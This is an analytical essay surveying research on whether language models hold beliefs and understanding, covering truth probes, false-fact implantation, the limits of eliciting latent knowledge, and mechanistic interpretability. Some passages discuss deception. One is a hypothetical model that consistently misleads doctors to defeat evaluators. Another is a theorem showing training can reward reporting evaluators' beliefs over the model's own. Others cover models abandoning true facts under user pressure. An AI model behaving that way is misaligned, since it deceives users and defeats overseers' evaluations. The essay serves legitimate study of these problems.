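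A single report can be a poor measurement even if the underlying belief is coherent. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model may have reached somewhat different beliefs through its reasoning in each. Its decision would then add information that the stated probability lacked. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test with z inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of the most capable models added little information beyond z. Pal and colleagues find it convincing that none of their confidence measures captures a "true" internal belief, but they think it equally possible that models have no fixed confidence to measure.

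A system can break the rules of probability and still have beliefs, as people do. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests did not necessarily give probabilities that added up. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation but often broke the rules across different ones, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs can vary between conversations. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested a simpler standard by repeatedly asking leading models clear questions, and found that they rarely contradicted themselves.

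Some mismatches between stated probabilities and choices are harder to explain away. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer. Adding more of this evidence raised the rate at which they committed to an answer by 48 percentage points, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50%. Someone who saw only the stated probabilities would have missed almost all of the change in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's cases contained real evidence and called for a single decision, so a model that is coherent in their study might not be coherent when given convincing but fabricated evidence.

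A mismatch could also occur because a model fails to use a belief it has. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) interprets the gap between belief and action this way, and people make similar mistakes when they know the odds but choose badly. This explanation is plausible for an occasional mistake, but if a state rarely influenced any decision, there would be little reason to call it a belief.

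### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could agree with all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator shows why. It could pass the kidney disease test almost perfectly by turning a patient's age and medical history into a probability and comparing that with whatever threshold a doctor entered. An interpretationist could grant the calculator a very simple belief, as with the thermostat, or point out that a language model can do the same for werewolves and survey experiments. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will find neither answer relevant.

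A sceptic could also deny that the answers come from a single state. A profile of an elderly patient with diabetes might raise the chance of a yes in every prompt because 13 separate habits each respond to age and diabetes. The answers would then move together even if the model never formed an overall judgement. Successful transfer to new framings makes this less likely, since separate habits would have no obvious reason to shift by the right amount when the threshold changes. But the models were told to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold to make its choice. The common source might then be the written text and not a lasting state of the model. On the functional account, an estimate that guides the decision like this could still count as a belief for the length of the conversation.

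The sceptic's strongest case is a model that deliberately pretends. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could not rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. Suppose a model has inferred that a patient is probably ill but is trying to mislead doctors. It could state a 10% probability of illness in one conversation, refuse the bet in another and advise against screening in a third. If it did this consistently, Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a z of about 0.1, and a safety evaluator who relied on that number would conclude that the model was honest.

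## Can beliefs be found inside a model?

A model that misleads doctors consistently enough could pass every test based on its answers and choices. But researchers can also look for evidence inside the model, because they can read every number it computes. If its internal activity showed that it represented a patient as ill while it told the doctor the patient was healthy, an evaluator would have good reason to suspect a lie. This approach suits representationalists, who look for beliefs in a system's internal states.

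### Training a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that learns to read a property from another model's internal activity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones in four fairly small language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they worked as follows:

1. Collect labelled sentences. One set had 1,594 sentences about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
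2. Give each sentence to the model and copy its activity at one layer, at the final full stop. By then the model has been able to gather information from the whole sentence. The activity is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Subtract the average list, which leaves only the differences between sentences.
4. Choose 4,096 multipliers, one for each number in the list. Multiplying and adding gives a score s, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability that the sentence is true. A computer adjusts the multipliers until these probabilities fit the labels on 1,116 of the sentences as well as possible.
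5. Test the probe on the other 478 sentences.

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the multipliers were 2 and −1. A sentence with the list (1, 0.5) would score 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A sentence with the list (−0.5, 1) would score −2, which gives 12%. Researchers call the multipliers a "truth direction" because sentences further along that direction get higher scores.

The probe's only input is the model's activity, so when it separates true sentences from false ones, that activity must contain information that correlates with truth. For the sentences about cities, the probe was almost perfectly accurate from the fourth layer onwards.

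### What the early probes were reading

That accuracy doesn't show that the probe detects belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can train probes only on settled facts, and that many other properties correlate with truth in such sentences. "Paris is in France" is true, easy to verify online, and believed by most Westerners, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties. The labels also record what is true, which may differ from what the model takes to be true.

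In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences like "Penguins can fly", none of which contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method on negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 can also fail to identify truth. It needs no labels because it looks for a feature that behaves consistently across a claim and its negation, but other properties, such as being widely believed, can be consistent in the same way.

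Part of the problem may have been which layers people probed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain sentences about cities and tested it on negated ones. At layers 4 to 10, it got almost all of them backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. We would expect this if early layers represent only whether a city and a country belong together, since adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing whether they do. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same plain sentences handled the negated ones well.

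Successful probes may just be picking up telltale wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training a classifier on the words alone, and it did little better than guessing on most sets of true and false sentences. In one comparison, the training sentences were plain and negated claims about cities, and the test sentences were negated claims about Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 50%, while probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained in 2023 on two sizes of Llama 2 scored 96% and 99%.

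Newer probes can also keep working after the model changes. For *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B, then used it unchanged in 15 models they had made by training Qwen further. In every one, a random true statement outscored a random false one at least 94% of the time. Each further-trained model was supposed to accept one of four descriptions of the world and reject the other three. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating a claim lowered its score if the model was supposed to accept it and raised it otherwise. But the probe is a weak basis for accusing a model of lying, where mistakes would be serious. With a threshold strict enough to keep false positives to 1%, it typically caught only half of the cases it should have.

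It is also plausible that a program that predicts text would keep track of truth, because doing so can improve its predictions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, because the truth or falsity of earlier statements helped it predict what came next.

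### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and a state that is often wrong can't do that. A probe failed this requirement on equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. When the prompt asked the model whether the equation was correct, the probe scored a random true equation above a random false one only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model may have been unable to do such calculations in one pass, in which case it had no belief for the probe to find.

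Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other, including when someone rephrases a claim, negates it or joins it to another with "and". A probe trained on sentences like "Seven is larger than two" should be able to judge "Seven is smaller than two". In *How High Is 0.6?*, the probe for the smaller Llama 2 got only 7% of the "smaller than" sentences right, the probe for the larger one got 55%, and the wording classifier got 0%. The smaller model's probe had probably learned something close to wording, such as whether the first number is large.

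Uniformity requires that the same way of reading a model's beliefs work across different subjects. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country, then tested it on claims about five cities. It ranked a true claim above a false one 57% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe trained on the longer lists. Information about truth was present in both cases, but in different directions. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees.

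*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps explain such results. It tested five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often failed on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. Models therefore seem to have some general truth directions and some narrow ones. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a new subject.

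### Why use needs an intervention

The last requirement is that the state affects what the model writes in the way a belief would. A probe can't establish this, because it reads a state without showing whether anything else in the model depends on it. Similarly, a mechanic can tell how hard an engine has been working from the warmth of the bonnet, even though that warmth doesn't affect the car's speed.

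Researchers therefore have to change the state and see whether the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, then pushed the models' internal activity towards the false end of the truth direction partway through the calculation. If a model then becomes less likely to answer "true" to a true statement, it was probably using that state. A push of the same size in a random direction is a useful control, since any large disturbance might disrupt the answer.

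Herrmann and Levinstein describe a stricter test for belief. A person is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model recommends the umbrella because it will keep the person dry. Researchers then alter the internal state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, the state functioned as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the state fails the test, even if a probe can read it accurately.

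Such tests are harder to interpret than tests of grammar. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" next instead of "are". But the expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, since an honest model and a deceptive one would write different things based on the same belief.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that intervening on narrow truth directions changed models' outputs more effectively than intervening on general ones. The direction most convenient for a probe may therefore not be the one the model mainly relies on.

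### Implanting false facts

It is hard to check a test of belief when nobody knows what the model believes to begin with. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, approached this by trying to create beliefs and then measuring how deep they went. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. The facts had four levels of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
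- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

The study compared three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to make Llama treat the fact as true, and the researchers used the most effective set. For mechanistic editing, they altered the weights that link a subject to a piece of information, for example so that Llama would give 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. For document training, they generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true, and trained Llama on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

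The first tests measured generality, meaning whether Llama used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For the false cake temperature, the researchers asked Llama to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both did well, although blatantly false facts had less effect on practical tasks. Editing did poorly and often implanted one piece of the story without the rest.

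The second group of tests measured robustness. The researchers told Llama that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the falsehood in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Beliefs implanted by prompting often failed these tests, while most of those implanted by training on documents passed. The exceptions were some of the blatant errors.

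Extra reasoning made little difference in a separate experiment, in which the researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The researchers also tried instructing a model to pretend that a fact was true. The model did well on ordinary questions, but much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on documents did better when told to do the same, which suggests that document training does more than teach a model to pretend.

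Finally, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatant errors. But the prompted beliefs were the ones that collapsed when challenged. This is a problem for anyone who relies on probes, because the probe's result did not show whether the model would maintain a claim under challenge.

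A stricter probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They searched for any direction that separated true from false across 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But after document training, it missed every falsehood about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

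Even if a probe can pick out a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it, because the probe may be detecting other differences. The generated documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the stricter probe relied partly on a feature for how normal something seems.

How well document training worked depended heavily on how plausible the false answer was. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to that answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation. Consistency between documents helped, but the credibility of the people and institutions named in them made almost no difference. People usually give more weight to a trusted source, so these beliefs may form in an unusual way even if they later behave like ordinary ones.

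### The inverse-cube law of gravity

Gravity is a quarter as strong at twice the distance under Newton's inverse-square law. It would be an eighth as strong under an inverse-cube law. After document training, Llama used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked what was false in a text that stated the inverse-cube law, Llama correctly identified the law.

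The model used the inverse-cube law in calculations but rejected it on inspection, so whether it counts as believing the law depends on which behavior defines belief.

The model may have criticized the law because asking what is false in a text implies that something is, and the law was an obvious candidate. This can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same request about more plausible implanted facts usually failed to find the falsehood. A useful control would be to make the request about a text that states the correct law. If the model objected to that too, its criticism of the false version would be weak evidence of what it believes.

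Another possibility is that the training added a rule for calculating without removing what the model had already learned about gravity, and the model uses one or the other depending on the request. Similarly, a driver who has moved house may give the new address correctly all day and still turn towards the old one on the way home.

Alternatively, the model may use the law without believing it, as a student ignores air resistance when an exercise requires it. This explanation fits the training less well, because the training never presented the law as an assumption.

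The results don't show which explanation is right. The most accurate description seems to be that the model calculates with one law and checks texts against another. This predicts both behaviours, while "it believes gravity follows an inverse-cube law" predicts only the calculations. Slocum and colleagues treat belief depth as a matter of degree, which allows for this case, but a single number for depth wouldn't show which test the model had failed.

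### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

People keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looks for anything similar in language models. It defines a core belief roughly as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that giving it up would force changes to the others.

The researchers chose five facts: the earth is not flat, the Apollo moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation, the user asserted the opposite of a fact, the model rejected it, and the user applied pressure without offering evidence against the fact itself. The user could appeal to friendship, argue that a model trained on text can't know anything,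 exploit the model's earlier concessions, or criticise its debating habits. They held five conversations per model and fact. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement in at least one of the five.

Every model gave in at some point. The 2025 models usually gave in within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship alone. GPT-4o wrote "Then let us walk together on this shared ground" and declared the earth flat. Some of the 2026 models resisted such appeals and gave in only to arguments about knowledge. They conceded first that their confidence came from training data they could not check, and then that they could not defend any particular claim.

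Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts did not function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. The conclusion is careful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the transcripts make it seem. The study counts one lapse in five conversations as capitulation, so the results don't show how often models give way. It also counts suspending judgement the same as endorsing a falsehood. The researchers did not test people, and a philosophy student might well admit after an hour of such arguments that she can't be certain 2 + 2 = 4, yet still rely on arithmetic in daily life.

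They also acknowledge that a model might just be going along with the user, and suggest checking whether its internal representation of the fact changes when it gives in. If a probe's reading for "the earth is round" stayed high while the model wrote that the earth is flat, that would be some evidence that the model was accommodating the user rather than changing its mind.

### Do probes need behavioural tests?

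In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that matching internal features to a list of requirements for belief is too fragile a method. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it.

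Accepted claims can guide what a system does, fit together and cover many subjects, so a state of acceptance could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough to detect this difference. They raise a similar problem about people with fragmented beliefs, who are guided by different beliefs in different contexts.

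They therefore want researchers to start by studying behaviour across many contexts, varying the model's training, the prompt wording, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

The prompted beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' study support Friedman and Duede. An ordinary probe rated those claims as true, and only the behavioural challenges showed how easily the model would abandon them. There is also more behaviour to study than there once was. Herrmann and Levinstein justified looking inside models partly by saying that models did not plan ahead or act on the world. That described the models of 2024 better than it describes models that carry out long tasks on a computer.

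But researchers can use a probe in more than one context. Suppose a user tells a coding model to assume, for an exercise, that a Linux computer runs Windows. Researchers could read the probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. If the model wrote Windows commands while the reading stayed at "Linux", that would look like acceptance. Such a test would take work to design, as Friedman and Duede say, but it would combine the two kinds of evidence. The requirement of use already combines them to some extent, since researchers check it by changing a model's internal state and watching what the model does.

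Behaviour alone also can't establish what a model believes if the model lies consistently enough. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms may produce important results, and deny only that it will be the largest part of the explanation. Their argument is convincing against relying on a probe alone.

### Can training make a model report its beliefs?

Developers could avoid the need for probes if they could train a model to say what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a certain kind of training can't guarantee this. The theorem makes these assumptions:

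- The model answers questions about the values of variables in its environment, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An honest answer is the value the model considers most probable, given what it observes.
- The model and its developers recognise the same variables, and the model is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but does make mistakes in at least one situation outside them.
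- The training is indifferent between all models that behave optimally in every training situation. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce a model that says what the evaluator would believe rather than what the model itself believes. The proof compares two goals, such as saying whether code works and predicting how an engineer will label it. If the engineer correctly labels every piece of code used in training, models with either goal give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training does not favor the honest model. Their answers differ later, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

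A second theorem applies when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. Every model that behaves optimally is then dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, if the best strategy depends on the situation and the model's answer affects the reward directly and in no other way.

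The assumption of indifference is the easiest to question. Real training methods probably favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, and an honest model might be simpler than one that also has to predict an engineer. But nobody has shown that training methods favour honesty, so developers who rely on this would be taking a risk. The first theorem also shows only that training *may* go wrong, and it covers only feedback on behaviour. The paper suggests using evidence from inside the model as feedback instead.

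Probes face a version of the same ambiguity because researchers train them on sentences that people can label. A probe that reads what the model believes and one that reads what the model expects people to believe could do equally well. Implanting the false fact that cakes are usually baked at 450°F does not separate the two, because the training documents present that temperature as standard practice and so also change what the model would expect bakers to say. A better test would implant a fact along with the information that almost everybody gets it wrong. A probe that reads belief should then rate the fact as true, while one that reads common opinion should rate it as false.

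## What do internal mechanisms show about understanding?

Researchers use probes to look for single beliefs, but understanding a subject is more like having a method for dealing with it. To find a method inside a model, researchers have to trace how the model gets from a question to an answer. Tracing suits model-based accounts, which locate understanding inside the system. The clearest example comes from a small network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock.

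### A clock with 113 hours

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Mathematicians call this modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

Their network was similar to a language model but tiny. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each pass through the training pairs adjusted the weights to improve the answers. It also shrank all the weights slightly, which favours simple solutions over ones that need many large weights.

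The network soon memorised the training sums, but it did badly on sums outside the training set for thousands of passes. After about 10,000 passes, its score on those sums jumped to almost 100%. Researchers call a delayed jump like this "grokking".

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had found:

1. Place each number on a circle. Each step from one number to the next covers 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.2 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2.
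2. Add the angles. The total is 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The circle takes care of subtracting 113.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The score is 1 for 13 and lower for everything else.
4. Do the same on several circles and add up the scores. On the circle above, 12 and 14 score 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart from 13. The network used five faster circles, on which each step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the angle. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total, while 12 and 14 score about −2.

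A wrong answer can still score high on one of the fast circles. For example, 21 scores 0.998 on the first but −0.99 on the next.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five circles made the answers considerably worse. When they kept the five circles and deleted everything else, the answers improved slightly, so the rest was probably leftover noise.

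They ran similar tests on earlier stages of training. The circles had formed gradually, between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen sums barely changed. Performance jumped later, when the steady shrinking of the weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who defined understanding by the test score would have seen almost no change during those 8,000 passes, even though the network was developing the method that later produced the jump.

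Later work has revised step 2. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks of several designs and found that most of them begin by adding the coordinates of the two points, not their angles. For 55 and 71, the sum points halfway between them, at 200.7 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 401.4 degrees, so later steps can still recover the answer, although the signal is weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The results of the deletion tests still hold, but the revision shows that researchers can correctly identify which parts of a network matter and still be partly wrong about what those parts do.

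The same method can also occupy very different amounts of a network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied the training procedure on a clock with 31 positions. Every procedure that produced the delayed jump led to a method based on circles. One procedure spread the work over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons (small calculating units) in a layer, and another over the equivalent of 254. An account of understanding that refers to mechanisms should therefore identify them by what they compute, as a functional definition would, and not by which neurons do the computing.

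### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the change in the network as *principled* understanding. They start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. A network that has memorised thousands of sums has thousands of separate facts. The circles connect those facts through one rule, which also gives the right answer for sums the network has never seen.

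It is a very narrow kind of understanding. A child who understands clocks can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one, but nobody can tell this network to switch, because the number 113 determines where it places every symbol. The network also can't explain its method or find a mistake in someone else's sum. Like EQUATION, the imaginary system that calculates falls from a formula, it fills only part of the role of understanding.

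Beckmann and Queloz distinguish two more basic kinds of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When they set the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength.

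*State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and can keep track of facts that change. The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity almost perfectly. When the researchers altered the model's record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is more convincing than the bridge result because the researchers could predict from the rules of Othello how the model's moves should change.

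The Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb are good enough when few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical of language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms.

### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) warn in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that inferences that work well for people may not work for AI systems. One of their examples is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, while another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

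A pupil who explains carrying correctly has probably just used it, so a teacher can learn about the pupil's method from the explanation. In Claude, separate mechanisms seem to produce the answer and the explanation, so doing well at one is weaker evidence about the other. Queloz and Beckmann interpret potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misuses it, in the same way. They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but think that people's abilities go together reliably enough for us to infer one from another. They don't measure how reliably, and plenty of students can recite a rule they can't apply, so the difference between people and models is probably one of degree.

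Failure to find an expected mechanism is also hard to interpret. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as a circle of twelve but doesn't add on that circle. It treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. The same 28 neurons help with addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

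To confirm this, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal activity from a month question into a plain addition problem, and the model tended to output the sum from the month question. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, it output the correct sum in 63% of trials. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. Someone who saw only the wrong month might conclude that the model couldn't do the addition.

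Success can also make a system seem to understand more than it does. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that accurately classified film reviews as positive or negative, but partly by relying on actors' names. Replacing a name with that of an actor who usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind often reversed the classification.

They also warn that a model may still understand when a known good mechanism is inactive, since another mechanism may be doing the same job. Their main evidence is *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Chen and colleagues found two small sets of connections, either of which was enough for GPT-2 to produce the right name every time with all other connections switched off. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and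 shared only 96.

This shows that either set is enough by itself, but not that the full model uses one as a backup for the other. When Chen and colleagues switched off either set and left everything else running, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the other set remained. The warning is still sound, because a researcher who has found one mechanism can't assume it is the only one.

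### A revised criterion

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates *sound circuitry* and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states match the structure of the subject and it would reliably give correct answers if it controlled the output. Sound circuitry can combine mechanisms that are unreliable on their own, like Claude's two pathways for addition, and different cases can activate different circuitry.

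Researchers can test each part separately, as the month questions show:

| Requirement | How to test it | Result for Llama's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is present | Read the internal states and check that they change as the subject requires | The internal activity encodes sums such as 14 |
| The case recruits it correctly | Vary the wording, the subject and the difficulty, and check that it still receives the right inputs | The same neurons add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers |
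| It controls the answer | Change its result and see whether the answer changes to match | Inserting a different sum usually changes the month as predicted, but a correct sum does not always lead to the correct month |

Any claim that a model understands something also needs to state the range of cases and conditions in which the requirements hold. For example, Llama got 82% of month questions right when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer fell in the next year. A model that can write out intermediate steps may also use its circuitry successfully in more cases than one that has to answer immediately.

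The criterion distinguishes the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how strongly that circuitry influences what the model does. A model that lacks sound circuitry needs to learn more about the subject, but if other mechanisms are overriding sound circuitry, strengthening it may be enough to fix the model. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of bracket balancing in which amplifying the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

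Llama's wrong months are harder to diagnose because researchers have to specify the task before they can say which requirement a model fails. If the task is to add, Llama has sound circuitry that fails to control the answer. But it may lack part of the circuitry needed to name a month, because it has no dependable way to turn 30 into June.

The largest models are too complex to trace in full. Queloz and Beckmann suggest studying one type of task at a time and adding behavioural tests, such as changing some details that should affect the answer and some that should not. These tests provide weaker evidence about the same requirements.

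### Can we talk about trust without talking about understanding?

Some critics would prefer to drop the word "understanding" and describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms. Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument. Suppose a model suggests a surprising diagnosis for a patient with puzzling symptoms, and a doctor has to decide whether to trust it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

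1. A purely mathematical description doesn't help her, because it applies equally well to a model that is right and to one that is talking nonsense.
2. She could say that both models match patterns, but she would then have to separate patterns that follow the causes of disease from superficial ones.
3. A good track record doesn't separate them. Two models could both score 95% on a medical benchmark, one of them by using shortcuts that will fail on this patient. She could look only at similar past cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she wants to find out.
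4. She therefore has to ask what produces the model's answers. She might ask whether they depend on the factors that cause the disease, whether they would survive irrelevant changes, and whether they fit together. Philosophers use the same questions to explain what understanding is.

She has then brought back the concept of understanding, or something very like it, under another name.

Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what an answer to her questions might look like. Anthropic's researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, then asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Its internal activity included a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can cause all of these symptoms. When the researchers suppressed that representation, Claude instead suggested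 checking for decreased appetite, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

A hospital manager could answer that the doctor only needs to know whether the model is reliable at that hospital, which is much easier to establish. If the hospital tries the model on 1,000 of its own patients, chosen at random, and the model diagnoses 950 correctly, its accuracy for patients chosen this way is probably between 93% and 97%, however it works internally. Medicine often relies on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

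The manager is right that reliability and understanding are different. The film review model was reliable on reviews like those in its training data, but it did not understand them by Queloz and Beckmann's criterion. A model can also have a deep understanding but a weak hold on it, which makes the model unreliable. If each can occur without the other, people who sort outputs by reliability are not just sorting them by understanding under another name.

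But the hospital's reliability figure applies only to patients like the ones it sampled, and the doctor turned to the model because her patient was unusual. To trust the model with this patient, she needs some reason to think that what made it succeed before will work again. Someone who learned that the film review model relied on actors' names would know when to stop trusting it, which they couldn't tell from its accuracy score. The reintroduction argument is persuasive for cases like these, but not for every decision about trust.

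Even then, checking the model's answer may be easier for the doctor than investigating the model. If the model suggests preeclampsia, she can measure the protein in the patient's urine, which is often raised in that condition. Similarly, a mathematician can accept a proof that a proof-checking program has verified without knowing how a model came up with it. Evidence about the model's understanding matters most when nobody can check the answer in time.

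Queloz and Beckmann's criterion also faces a version of their own objection to track records. To judge whether circuitry is sound, researchers have to compare it with the real structure of the subject. This is easy for clock arithmetic and possible for a well-known disease, but much harder for a disease that nobody has identified. Researchers could show that a model reasons soundly about known diseases and infer that it will do so about an unidentified one. Like an inference from a benchmark score, this goes beyond the cases they tested, although knowing the mechanism gives them a better basis for it.

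## Does the argument from physics carry over to AI minds?

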